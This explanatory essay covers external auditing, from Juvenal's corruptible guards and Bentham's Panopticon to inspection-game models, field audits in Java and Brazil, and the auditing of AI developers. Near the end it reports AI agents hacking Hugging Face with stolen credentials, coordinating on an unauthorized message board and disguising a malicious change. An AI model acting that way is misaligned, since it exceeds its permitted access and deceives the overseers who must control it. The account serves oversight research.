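# The watchtower model of auditing: an outside guard, and how the guard can be corrupted

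## What an outside auditor is and why its honesty is in question

In the watchtower model of auditing, someone outside an organisation examines it and reports to people who cannot examine it themselves. Accountants do this for company finances, and inspectors do it for factories and kitchens. In recent years, researchers, governments and companies have begun to apply the model to AI developers. The name is descriptive and does not belong to any school of thought, though engineers of cryptocurrency payment channels also use "watchtower" for a service that looks out for cheating while a user is offline. People who rely on an audit have to trust the auditor instead of the company, and the company has a strong incentive to influence what the auditor writes.

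A used-car inspection is a small example of the same arrangement. The seller knows whether the gearbox slips, but the buyer doesn't and can't take it apart to check, so a garage inspects the car and the buyer relies on its report to decide. The seller and the car together are the *audited party*, meaning whoever or whatever is being examined. The garage is the *auditor*. The buyer is the *relying party*, who acts on the report without seeing the evidence behind it. In larger cases, the audited party is a company, official or system, and the relying party is a crowd of investors, customers or citizens, or a regulator acting for them.

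Asking the seller would not help, because sellers give the same answer whether the gearbox is good or bad. Learning to inspect gearboxes would help, but it takes too much effort for a single purchase. A company, moreover, will not open its files to every member of the public, and some of what they contain (trade secrets, or details that would help an attacker) should stay private. An auditor can inspect the files once on behalf of thousands of people. Honest sellers want this too, because buyers discount their assurances along with everyone else's.

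Financial auditing rests on the same reasoning. According to *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025), the purpose of an audit is to provide confidence that a company's financial statements present its position fairly in all material respects, which roughly means without errors large enough to change a reader's decision. The paper finds little agreement on what makes an audit good and settles on accuracy as the test. That seems right, because people can feel confident in accounts that are wrong.

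### Kinds of audit

Audits can be sorted by the examiner's relation to the party being examined. In a first-party audit, which companies usually call an internal audit, the examiner works for that party, as when the dealership's own mechanic checks the car. In a second-party audit, the examiner works for someone on the other side of the deal, such as a buyer who brings a mechanic along or a carmaker that inspects its brake supplier. A third-party auditor is neither part of the audited party nor its supplier or customer.

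That last definition doesn't specify who pays the auditor. A seller may well order and pay for the inspection before advertising the car, and companies with publicly traded shares ordinarily pay the accounting firms that audit them. The term "third-party" therefore describes the auditor's position relative to the buyer and seller, but doesn't establish whether the auditor is independent. The buyer's own mechanic may have a better incentive to find faults, but other buyers never see the mechanic's report, and the seller can fairly suspect that it is a bargaining tool.

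Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) is an early statement of the case for outside auditors of AI. Apollo tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour and was describing its own intended role. It argued that a developer's own staff may soften their findings without being asked, or go easy because they do not want colleagues to think they are slowing the work down. An outsider also sees the systems of several developers, while each developer usually sees only its own. Several independent audits are less likely than one to miss a fault, but only to the extent that the auditors' blind spots differ. Two auditors with the same tests and the same restricted access will tend to miss the same things.

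Apollo conceded in passing that external auditors have "some perverse incentives" of their own, but put off discussing them. Apollo does external auditing itself, so this concession is more credible than its recommendation of external auditing.

Audits also differ in what they examine. In an audit of a model, auditors might test whether the AI system can help someone break into a computer network, or whether it misleads the people testing it. In an audit of a company's practices, they might examine who can copy the model's weights (the numbers that store its abilities), whether staff follow the company's published release rules, and what happens when a test goes badly.

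Apollo Research divided auditing into five types: evaluations of the AI system itself, and audits of training design, deployment, security and governance. Security and governance audits mostly cover the organisation. Training-design and deployment audits fall somewhere between the system and the organisation, since they cover a company's plans for making or releasing a particular system.

Auditing an AI model differs from auditing its developer in the way that testing one car differs from checking whether the dealership winds back its odometers. Neither check can replace the other. A clean result for one car is weak evidence about next month's stock, and a dealership with excellent procedures can still sell a car with a cracked engine block. The gap is wider for AI because what a system can do depends partly on what Apollo calls its affordances, the resources and opportunities it has for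 affecting the world. A developer that connects a model to the internet after an audit has changed what the auditor tested, and someone has to watch the company as well as the model to know that this has happened.

Apollo also listed limits of auditing that would exist even if every auditor were honest. Developers may tune their systems to pass the tests, or use an audit to look safer than they are. Tests of behaviour cannot prove that a system is safe, and auditors' recommendations need a regulator's authority behind them.

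### Juvenal's guards

The best-known phrase for the problem of the corruptible auditor, *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes?* ("Who will guard the guards themselves?"), comes from the sixth Satire of Juvenal, a Roman poet of the late first and early second centuries. The narrator spends nearly 700 lines trying to talk a man out of marriage. He has heard friends advise husbands to bolt the door and keep their wives in, and he replies by asking who will guard the guards. In the short version of the passage, he adds that the wife plans ahead and begins her affairs with them.

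A longer version explains how she does it. The guards keep silent about her affairs *hac mercede*, "at this price", which is usually read as sex with her. Everyone involved then keeps quiet about a crime they all share in.

People now quote the line about governments, police forces and power in general, and economists have offered formal answers to it. Some credit it to Plato, but a speaker in his *Republic* finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Juvenal's worry is narrower, and closer to auditing. His guards know exactly what is going on, which is why the wife approaches them first. Once a guard accepts what she offers, he cannot report her without reporting himself. Meanwhile the husband, with his door bolted and guarded, may well feel safer than he did before he hired anyone. Such a deal is now called *collusion*, in which the auditor hides or softens a finding in return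 for something of value.

Juvenal may not have written any of this. The longer version was unknown until 1899, when E. O. Winstedt, an Oxford undergraduate, found thirty-four new lines of the poem in a manuscript from around 1100. *Ausonius' Juvenal and the Winstedt Fragment* (Sosin, 2000) lists the scholars on each side: A. E. Housman and J. P. Postgate defended the lines in 1899, F. Bücheler rejected them that same year, and J. A. Willis rejected them in his 1997 edition. The short version is also in doubt, because modern editors tend to think someone else inserted it later.

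Sosin's own evidence comes from Ausonius, a fourth-century poet from Bordeaux, whose memorial poem for his sister reads like a reply to the disputed lines. The sister stays at home and learns good conduct from her family, while the wife in the fragment learns bad conduct from disreputable tutors. Ausonius also uses the words *seria vitam* at the same place in the verse as the fragment's *seria vitae*. If Sosin is right, an educated reader knew the passage as part of the sixth Satire some seven centuries before anyone copied the surviving manuscript. This is evidence that the lines are old, but Sosin does not claim that it settles who wrote them. The point about guards holds whoever wrote the lines, since the wife corrupts the guards first in both versions.

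### Bentham's inspection tower

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, took up Juvenal's question while describing a literal watchtower. He set out the plan in letters from Russia in 1787, crediting the idea to his brother Samuel, and published them in 1791. *Panopticon* describes a circular building with cells around the rim and the inspector in a central room, which Bentham called the "lodge" and later readers tend to call the "tower". In his sample dimensions, the building is 100 feet across and has 48 cells on each storey, so four storeys of cells hold 192 prisoners.

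Lighting and sightlines matter more than the building's size. Each cell has a window in the outer wall and an open iron grating on the inner side, so daylight passes through the cell and shows the prisoner to the inspector. At night, lamps with reflectors light the cells. The inspector's lodge has blinds on its windows and partitions inside, so that no light shines through to reveal whether anyone is there. Bentham names the inspector's central position and the means of "seeing without being seen" as the two essentials.

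He meant the lodge to be occupied because, he wrote, it was important that each prisoner actually be under inspection for as much of the time as possible. He therefore wanted the head keeper to live there with his family, the larger the better. With little else to entertain them, the whole family would watch the cells as bored townspeople watch the street, though the prison would pay only the keeper.

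Bentham's answer to Juvenal, in Letter VI, covers only subordinates. The under-keepers work in full view of the head keeper, just as the prisoners do, so he knows whether they are doing their duty, and a prisoner they mistreat has some hope of redress from him. Bentham quotes the Latin and calls this a satisfactory answer to "one of the most puzzling of political questions". But a head keeper who has himself struck a bargain, or who profits from the mistreatment, sees everything and does nothing about it.

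Bentham has a different remedy for the head keeper: letting other people into the lodge. Judges and magistrates already inspected prisons, but in prisons of the old design they had to open cells one at a time. In a prison of nine hundred cells, staff could tidy the worst ones and coach the inmates while the visitor was busy elsewhere. From the lodge, a visitor would see the whole prison at once, before anyone could prepare it.

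Bentham goes further and proposes opening the doors to the public, "the great open committee of the tribunal of the world". Some visitors would come to see an imprisoned friend and others out of curiosity, but he thinks their motives do not matter. They would help a faithful keeper and be witnesses against an unfaithful one.

This proposal is serious because a keeper can bribe one magistrate far more easily than a stream of strangers. But visitors learn only what they can see from where they stand. In a footnote to the next letter, Bentham allows that a rail might keep them at a distance from the cells, and that in some cases the prison might forbid them to speak to prisoners at all. A visitor behind the rail could notice a starved or injured inmate, but not a false entry in the account books or a private agreement between the keeper and a supplier. Bentham never got to try the idea in the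 penitentiary he wanted. The Yale edition of his *Selected Writings* (2011) records that he got as far as contracts and sites in the 1790s before the authorities finally turned the project down.

The French philosopher Michel Foucault, the plan's most influential modern reader, drew a different conclusion from the indifference to motives. In his account, anyone could operate the building, even a servant or a malicious child, and the prisoner becomes more anxious as the number of casual observers grows. He treats the visitors as added pressure on the prisoner and leaves out their power over the keeper. Marchesin (2025), in *Il Demopticon di Jeremy Bentham*, objects that readings derived from Foucault's separate the Panopticon from the rest of Bentham's political thought, which strongly favoured representative democracy. Letter VI supports this objection, at least on the open doors.

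Foucault's description may fit a prison, but it does not fit an audit. An empty tower can still keep prisoners in order if they believe someone may be watching. An audit has to give true information to a third party who relies on it. If nobody was in the tower, or the person there had been bought, that party holds a worthless report and has no way of knowing it.

### Three ways a guard fails

A guard can fail in three ways. It may not look, as when a garage signs the sheet without lifting the bonnet. It may be unable to see, as when the seller has locked the bonnet or the fault shows only at speeds the garage isn't allowed to drive. Or it may see and not tell, as when the mechanic finds a crack but leaves it out because the seller sends the garage twenty cars a month. The seller can corrupt the inspection by hiding the evidence from an honest guard or by buying the silence of one who has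 seen it. A guard who stands to lose the seller's business may also choose not to look.

Accounting research has a compact definition that covers much of this. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, cite the one that DeAngelo gave in 1981, under which audit quality is the joint probability that an auditor both discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. Splitting discovery into looking and being able to see gives three factors:

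P(fault reported) = P(auditor looks) × P(finds the fault, if it looks) × P(reports the fault, if it finds it)

Because the factors multiply, a high value for one cannot make up for a very low value for another. In an invented example, a garage properly inspects 90 per cent of cars, finds 80 per cent of the serious faults in those cars, and reports half of the faults it finds, so it reports 36 per cent of all serious faults. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 cars have such a fault, and that the garage never invents one. It flags 72 cars and passes 928, of which 128 are faulty. A buyer with a clean report has about a 14 per cent chance of getting a faulty car, compared with 20 per cent without a report. If the garage reported every serious fault it found, that chance would be about 6.5 per cent.

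The buyer cannot tell any of this from the report, because a clean report looks the same whichever factor failed. The arithmetic is probably too optimistic as well, since it treats omissions as random. A seller gains most from leaving out the worst faults, so those are the most likely to be missing.

In practice, these failures can overlap. A garage that depends on a seller's business has nothing to suppress if it never asks to look under the bonnet, and it can truthfully say that it reported everything it found. *Capture*, a lasting bias in the auditor towards the audited party's interests, can produce the same clean report as a bribe without any money changing hands, and it leaves much less evidence.

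## How inspection changes the behaviour of the inspected

The prospect of inspection can change what a seller does before any inspector arrives. While a buyer needs the inspection report to be true, a seller deciding whether to mend a cracked engine block or hide it is concerned with the likely consequences of hiding it.

For a violation to cost anything, someone has to inspect, the inspection has to detect the violation, the inspector has to report it, and the report has to lead to a penalty:

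expected penalty = P(inspection) × P(detection) × P(report) × size of penalty

Inspection deters misconduct only if there is some chance of detecting it, some chance that the inspector will report it, and a penalty that the audited party minds. A thorough inspector whose reports are ignored deters nobody, and neither does an enormous fine for something no inspection can detect. A bribe weakens the deterrent by lowering the chance of a report. The penalty need not be a fine, since a lost sale or a lost election may deter just as well.

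Suppose for now that the inspector reports everything it finds. Let *g* be what a company gains from a violation, *f* the fine, *p* the chance of an inspection and *d* the chance that an inspection detects the violation. If the company keeps its gain even when caught, violating stops paying when

p × d × f > g

If a violation brings a gain of 10 and the fine is 50, the chance of inspection has to exceed 20 per cent to deter it, assuming perfect detection. If inspections detect only half of all violations, the chance has to exceed 40 per cent. If the inspector also reports only 40 per cent of what it detects, the expected fine is 10 even when inspection is certain, which only equals the gain.

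An inspection can deter sellers from hiding faults even when it informs buyers poorly. The garage in the earlier example reported only 36 per cent of serious faults, which is poor service to a buyer. But if a seller would gain 10 by hiding a fault and be fined 50 if the garage reported it, the expected fine would be 18, so the seller would do better to mend the car.

### The inspection game

The formula treats the chance of inspection as independent of how companies behave. On that assumption, a government could save money by doubling the fine and halving the inspections, and deter as many companies as before, because only the product matters. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, argued that this kind of reasoning treats the inspector like the weather. Police who find that all drivers are keeping to the speed limit have less reason to watch the road, whereas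 rain is no less likely when everybody stays indoors. He called the mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone on his island until he found a footprint.

This invented example adds costs and rewards for the inspector. Each inspection costs the inspector 6, and catching a violation is worth 40 to it, whether in money, promotion or satisfaction. Inspections always detect violations, and the company's gain from a violation is still 10 and its fine still 50.

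| | Inspector inspects | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Company violates | Company −40, inspector +34 | Company +10, inspector 0 |
| Company complies | Company 0, inspector −6 | Company 0, inspector 0 |

If the inspector always inspects, companies comply, and the inspector spends 6 on each inspection and finds nothing. If it stops, companies violate and inspecting becomes worthwhile again. The only stable outcome is a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which the inspector inspects some of the time, companies violate some of the time, and neither side can do better by changing its own rate.

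For the mixture to hold, each side's rate has to leave the other side indifferent. Companies are indifferent when the expected fine equals the gain, so p × 50 = 10 and the inspection rate is 20 per cent. The inspector is indifferent when the expected value of a catch equals the cost of looking. If *v* is the share of companies that violate, then v × 40 = 6, and the violation rate is 15 per cent. Writing *k* for the cost of an inspection and *w* for the worth of a catch, and allowing for imperfect detection, the two rates are

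inspection rate = g / (d × f)

violation rate = k / (d × w)

The size of the fine does not affect the violation rate in the long run. Doubling it to 100 would make companies comply at first, because a 20 per cent chance of losing 100 outweighs a gain of 10. The inspector would then find nothing and inspect less. Eventually the inspector would check 10 per cent of companies, down from 20, and 15 per cent of companies would violate, as before. Tsebelis proved that paying people more to obey the law also leaves the violation rate unchanged and reduces enforcement. In this game, violations fall only if inspections become cheaper or better at detecting them, or if the inspector gains more from each catch.

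Theorists still disagree about whether the size of the penalty matters. Tsebelis held that the players need not be very clever, because the same mixture of strategies emerges if each side moves towards whatever has worked better so far. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025), from a physics institute at the University of São Paulo, calls the irrelevance of the penalty a paradox that undermines deterrence policy, and claims that it disappears in finite populations.

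The assumption that the inspector can't commit itself in advance is probably the most important one for anyone designing an audit. In this example, an inspector bound to check 25 per cent of companies, whatever it finds, makes violating unprofitable for all of them. A larger fine then does help, because a lower binding rate is enough to deter violations. The commitment is hard to keep because the inspector goes on paying for visits that find nothing, but a fixed schedule or a public lottery can hold it to the promised rate.

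Paying auditors more for each unsafe company they catch can backfire. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models a market in which AI auditors choose whether to invest in good methods, and AI companies see that choice before deciding whether to develop their systems safely. Some companies behave safely only if they face a good auditor. That auditor then catches almost nobody, so a payment for each catch doesn't cover its higher costs, and auditors stop investing. Bova et al. propose that governments pay auditors unless there is evidence that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have detected.

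This seems right about the incentive, but it puts a heavy burden on the government, which must find what the auditor missed. The result also comes from a simulation with 50 auditors and 50 companies, in which low-quality auditors detect nothing at all. It is a reason to worry about bounties for auditors, but provides little evidence of how large the effect would be in a real market.

### Village roads in Indonesia

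The best field evidence on announced audits comes from a road-building programme on Java. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes a randomised experiment in 608 villages, each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800, more than its ordinary annual budget. Local teams bought the materials and hired the workers, and could steal by billing for rocks that never arrived or wages that nobody received.

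Officials in 283 of the villages learned before construction began that the central government's audit agency would certainly audit the project. The other 325 villages kept the usual audit chance of about 4 per cent. Olken assigned audits by subdistrict, because officials who heard that auditors were visiting the next village might have expected a visit themselves. The auditors would read their findings aloud at an open village meeting.

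Olken measured the theft independently of the auditors. Engineers dug ten holes in each finished road to estimate how much material it contained, while surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. The "missing" money was the gap between the road's estimated cost and the spending the village reported. Some sand always blows off the truck, so Olken also built four short test roads to estimate how much material honest builders lose.

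In villages without a guaranteed audit, 27.7 per cent of spending on the main road items was missing, compared with 19.2 per cent in villages with one. If audits had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time. For roads and smaller works such as culverts combined, the equivalent probability is about 3 per cent. One of Olken's alternative calculations reduces the effect on roads to 4.8 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance, but it also effectively discards about a quarter of the groups within which he had randomised. The difference between the villages is more reliable than either percentage alone, because both percentages depend on normal losses estimated from test roads.

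Most of the improvement seems to have come from the threat of an audit. Villages that auditors visited both during and after construction did no better than villages they visited only at the end, after the engineers had taken their measurements.

Officials who knew they would be audited still failed to account for almost a fifth of the money. Since the audit was certain, the weakness must have been at a later stage. Auditors reported at least one problem in 90 per cent of the villages, but mostly problems with paperwork. Half of the villages had not kept the daily expenditure ledger properly, and 38 per cent had not followed the rules for choosing suppliers. When auditors found no receipt for 300 sacks of cement, that was suspicious but did not prove theft. In any case, village officials were rarely prosecuted.

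The auditors seem to have been fairly honest, since villages that scored better on their administrative checklist also had less money missing according to the engineers. Consequences also mattered, as audits had the strongest effect where the village head faced an election within two years. Olken's estimates imply that only about 6 per cent of spending would go missing in such villages when audited.

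Project officials facing an audit gave more jobs to their relatives, and the auditors did not check for family ties. Olken suggests that this hiring may have replaced some of the theft, though he allows that officials who wanted a better road might have hired relatives because they trusted them to work.

He also tested something close to Bentham's public visitors. In randomly chosen villages, his team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and in some of these villages it added anonymous comment forms. Attendance rose by about 40 per cent. The invitations reduced missing wages, but total missing spending did not fall measurably. Villagers had a personal reason to notice an unpaid wage, but each could leave checking the depth of the gravel to someone else.

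Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) went back to this experiment in another paper titled *Monitoring Corruption*. They found that public participation had a large effect in villages without a guaranteed audit, but no effect in villages with one. They argue that people stop watching when they think a capable auditor is doing it for them. If so, adding an official guard can weaken the unofficial ones, and their benefits shouldn't be added up as though they were independent.

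### Audits by lottery in Brazil

Unlike the village officials in Java, who knew that the auditors were coming, Brazilian mayors did not know whether they would be audited. In 2003 the federal comptroller's office began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. By February 2015 it had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities. For each audit, it sent 10 to 15 auditors for a week or two, published their report online and passed it to prosecutors and the federal police.

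The lottery sometimes picked the same municipality twice. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) used these repeat selections to compare, within each draw, municipalities that had been audited before with those facing their first audit. Chance had decided which municipalities were audited earlier, and both groups had the same probability of selection in that draw, so a difference in what the auditors found should reflect the earlier audit.

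Municipalities with an earlier audit had 7.9 per cent fewer acts of corruption. The earlier audit had no detectable effect on mismanagement, such as badly stored food or incomplete forms. It also raised the likelihood of later legal action, meaning a police crackdown or the conviction of a mayor, by about 20 per cent, or roughly 30 extra cases on a base of 140.

Avis and colleagues attribute the drop in corruption mainly to what mayors learned about their risk of being audited. A municipality's chance of selection in any one lottery averaged only 1.3 per cent, but over a mayor's term it ranged from 8.6 to 26.4 per cent depending on the state, and nobody could predict how many lotteries the government would hold. News from nearby municipalities seems to have influenced mayors' estimates of their risk. One blogger reported that a mayor fled in a small plane after hearing on the radio that police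 had arrested his neighbour. Each additional audited neighbour was associated with 7.5 per cent less corruption in municipalities with an AM radio station and 10.4 per cent less in those with local television. In municipalities without local media, neighbouring audits had no detectable effect.

The 7.9 per cent fall in Brazil isn't directly comparable with the fall of about 30 per cent in Java. Olken compared a certain audit with an unlikely one, while the Brazilian study compared places that had already been audited with places that had not, when both faced the same risk of a future audit. The Brazilian figure probably understates the effect of the whole programme, because mayors in the comparison group also heard about the audits on the radio. But the study measured corruption by the auditors' own findings, so mayors who had merely learned to hide it better would look more honest. Avis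 and colleagues tested for this and found no support for it, but they had no independent measure of corruption like the holes dug in the roads for Olken's study.

They also built a model of mayors' choices to separate the possible causes. In the model, fear of legal costs accounts for 72 per cent of the reduction, and elections for much less. In simulations, raising those costs by 10 per cent cuts corruption by about 9.8 per cent. This is compatible with Tsebelis's result that harsher penalties change nothing in the long run, because his result requires an inspector that relaxes when people behave. A lottery keeps drawing names however honest the mayors have become, and Olken's audits went ahead as promised, so both studies fit the simpler calculation in which the chance of inspection is fixed.

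### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 shows what happens when several parts of the chain are weak at once. The law, in force since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs and promotions. Employers who use such software must get an independent audit for race and sex bias every year, post the results on their websites and notify applicants. Legislators elsewhere have since turned to AI developers, but this law was the first of its kind, and people have had time to check how it works.

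In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), the study based on their work, 18 employers had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice.

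Some of the roughly 95 per cent of employers for which no report was found may not have been breaking the law. They may not have used such software, or they may have used it and decided that the law did not apply. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore run identical software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its own hiring process. The study uses the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether there should have been one. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

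The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students could not see notices that employers sent only after someone applied. Even so, the study explains why an employer might have had little to fear. Enforcement depended on complaints, but applicants could seldom tell that a tool had scored them or that the law covered it. The researchers knew of no complaints at publication. The city also had no central register of audits that anyone could use to find missing ones.

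The expected penalty is very small because the chance of detection is close to zero, even though fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or up to $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. Publishing could cost more. The law sets no limit on how biased a tool may be, but under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, it is a warning sign if a group is selected at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group. An employer that posted such a result would give evidence to regulators and to rejected applicants' lawyers.

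The published results are roughly what one would expect if employers had acted on this. Of 386 ratios in the reports that the study examined, only nine fell below four-fifths. Yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fall short of that standard, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This doesn't prove that employers hid bad results, because nobody outside can count the unpublished ones. The law did change the conduct of at least one employer, which told the researchers that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York in order to comply.

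More audits have appeared since. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered all 116 that they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Their count does not give a new compliance rate, because it covers a longer period and is not limited to the 391 employers, and the number of employers that should have posted an audit remained unknown.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office examines public agencies, published a review of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, up to June 2025. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had looked at 32 companies and found minimal non-compliance, whereas the Comptroller's staff identified 17 potential violations. The Comptroller's count is also uncertain,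 because it is unclear which tools the law covers. But a gap that wide suggests that the department was missing problems even when it looked. The review also criticised the department's handling of complaints and called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers, warned in January 2026 that stricter enforcement might follow. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) calls for a study and a public report on how automated hiring tools and other algorithmic tools affect employees. Better handling of complaints would raise the chance that a violation leads to a fine, but employers could still avoid the audit by deciding that their software falls outside the law, unless someone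 can examine how they use it.

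## What the auditor may see and publish

An honest auditor can still produce a useless report, even one in which every sentence is true, if the audited party controls the evidence. For example, a car seller who can't bribe the buyer's mechanic may still be able to limit the inspection to twenty minutes, forbid a test drive, let the mechanic question only the salesman, and strike out lines before the buyer sees the report.

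Who chooses the restrictions matters at least as much as how tight they are. Suppose again that 200 of every 1,000 cars have a serious fault. If a garage inspects every car fully, finds 80 per cent of the faults and reports them all, a buyer with a clean report has about a 5 per cent chance of getting a faulty car. If sellers close off half of each car at random, that chance rises to 13 per cent. If each seller of a faulty car knows where the fault is and closes off that half, the garage finds nothing and the chance is 20 per cent, the same as with no report.

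An AI developer has more ways to do this than a car dealer. It can limit the audit to the model the public uses, while its staff work with a stronger one. It can allow the auditor only a few days on site when the relevant logs would take weeks to read. It can choose which employees the auditor interviews, or reject a member of the auditor's team, perhaps the one who knows where to look. It can redact passages from the report before publication. A confidentiality agreement can also forbid the auditor to mention that it asked for something and didn't get it.

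Most of these controls also serve a legitimate purpose. An auditor that works for several developers could leak one company's secrets to another or have them stolen. In August 2026, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR's precautions also keep some information from the public. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, which apply to its relationships with AI companies and its funding as well as to what those companies show it.

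One simple protection is to let the auditor say what it did not see. If a garage inspecting a used car reports that the seller refused to let it examine the gearbox, the buyer can assume the worst, so sellers with sound gearboxes have a reason to allow the examination. This works less well for AI companies, because a developer with nothing to hide may still refuse to show outsiders how its model works for fear that competitors will copy it. Even so, readers would know which conclusions depend on evidence the auditor examined and which depend on the company's word.

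### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a scale for how far readers can trust an audit of a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models. The contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, another organisation that evaluates AI. Some of the people who want deeper access therefore helped write the standard that calls for it, though the paper notes that contributors need not endorse all of it.

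The scale has four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they take less for granted and examine more of the company, including how it makes decisions about safety. At AAL-4, they can rule out "materially significant deception" by the audited party.

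Suppose a company claims that none of its models has tried to get around its safeguards during internal use. An AAL-1 auditor could report that it found no such attempt in its own tests or in the records the company supplied. An AAL-2 auditor, who sees more non-public material and relies less on the company's statements, could also judge whether the company's monitoring would have caught one. An AAL-3 auditor would take still less on trust, and only an AAL-4 auditor could conclude that the company had not hidden an attempt.

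Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level reached in practice as of January 2026. They recommended that every frontier developer start there, and that the few with the most advanced models aim to reach AAL-2 soon. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible. If they are right, no auditor can yet rule out that a frontier developer has deceived it about something important.

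The same paper proposes that auditors choose their own methods and widen the scope if their findings call for it. A few members of the team might read the most sensitive files on site, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Since a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when those assumptions no longer held. Companies could correct factual errors. The public might get a redacted version, while the board, executives and sometimes a regulator would receive the full report. These recipients would have the power to act on the evidence, but directors and executives belong to the audited company, so outsiders gain much more from the regulator's copy than from the board's.

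### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI used to report outside testers' findings itself. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), it named METR and Apollo Research among its testers and said it described their findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models. Under that practice, the audited company decides which findings are relevant.

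METR wrote its own account of a pilot assessment early in 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a task. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens with a "redaction summary statement", according to which the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report notes it.

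A harder case came in July, when OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, hacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days. They coordinated through a message board that OpenAI had not authorized. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, worked with them under contract.

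OpenAI at first allowed the August reviewers two days on its premises, then invited them back twice to examine more data and run more experiments, for a total of six days. METR had written in July that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A full investigation would also examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would deal with the cause. METR accepted that a narrower inquiry could establish basic facts sooner, and the August review is best read as an inquiry of that kind.

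The investigators could not query the main model involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented anyone from testing what the model would have done in slightly different circumstances. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* complained that the team had been limited to seven questions, none about whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

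The investigators had so much material and so little time that they "had to heavily delegate" the reading to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they called significantly worse than those of human researchers. Readers who checked the report's footnotes say the team mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a minor part in the incident. In one case, an agent under investigation had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, and had described the change so that it looked innocuous. The first analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. The investigators saw no evidence that either analysis agent was lying. Mother Jones reports that Greenblatt later wrote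 that such agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

OpenAI also covered the cost of this AI analysis, which the team estimated at about $400,000 at list prices. The investigators could have read far less without that help, but it meant that the audited party supplied both the evidence and the tools for reading it.

The August report carries a redaction statement like the one in the spring pilot. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. The statement is useful because they read the removed passages, but it can't cover records that OpenAI never showed them or incidents outside the agreed dates of 26 June to 13 July.

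The review still did OpenAI some harm. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigators, credits them with revealing the scale of the incident. The investigators also published the review's weaknesses, and most of the criticism above draws on those admissions.

### The September pledges and three dismissals

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the pace at which their models improve. As a first step, he proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access to some of its internal systems and staff. That day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, Altman promised employee-level access. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes the promise more loosely,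 as one to follow Anthropic in expanding access for outside evaluators.

Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence later that month, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes it as an agreement to conduct independent evaluations, and OpenAI says it agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls". This is a weaker commitment than employee-level access, because a company could let an assessor examine a handful of controls for a few weeks and reasonably claim to have honoured it.

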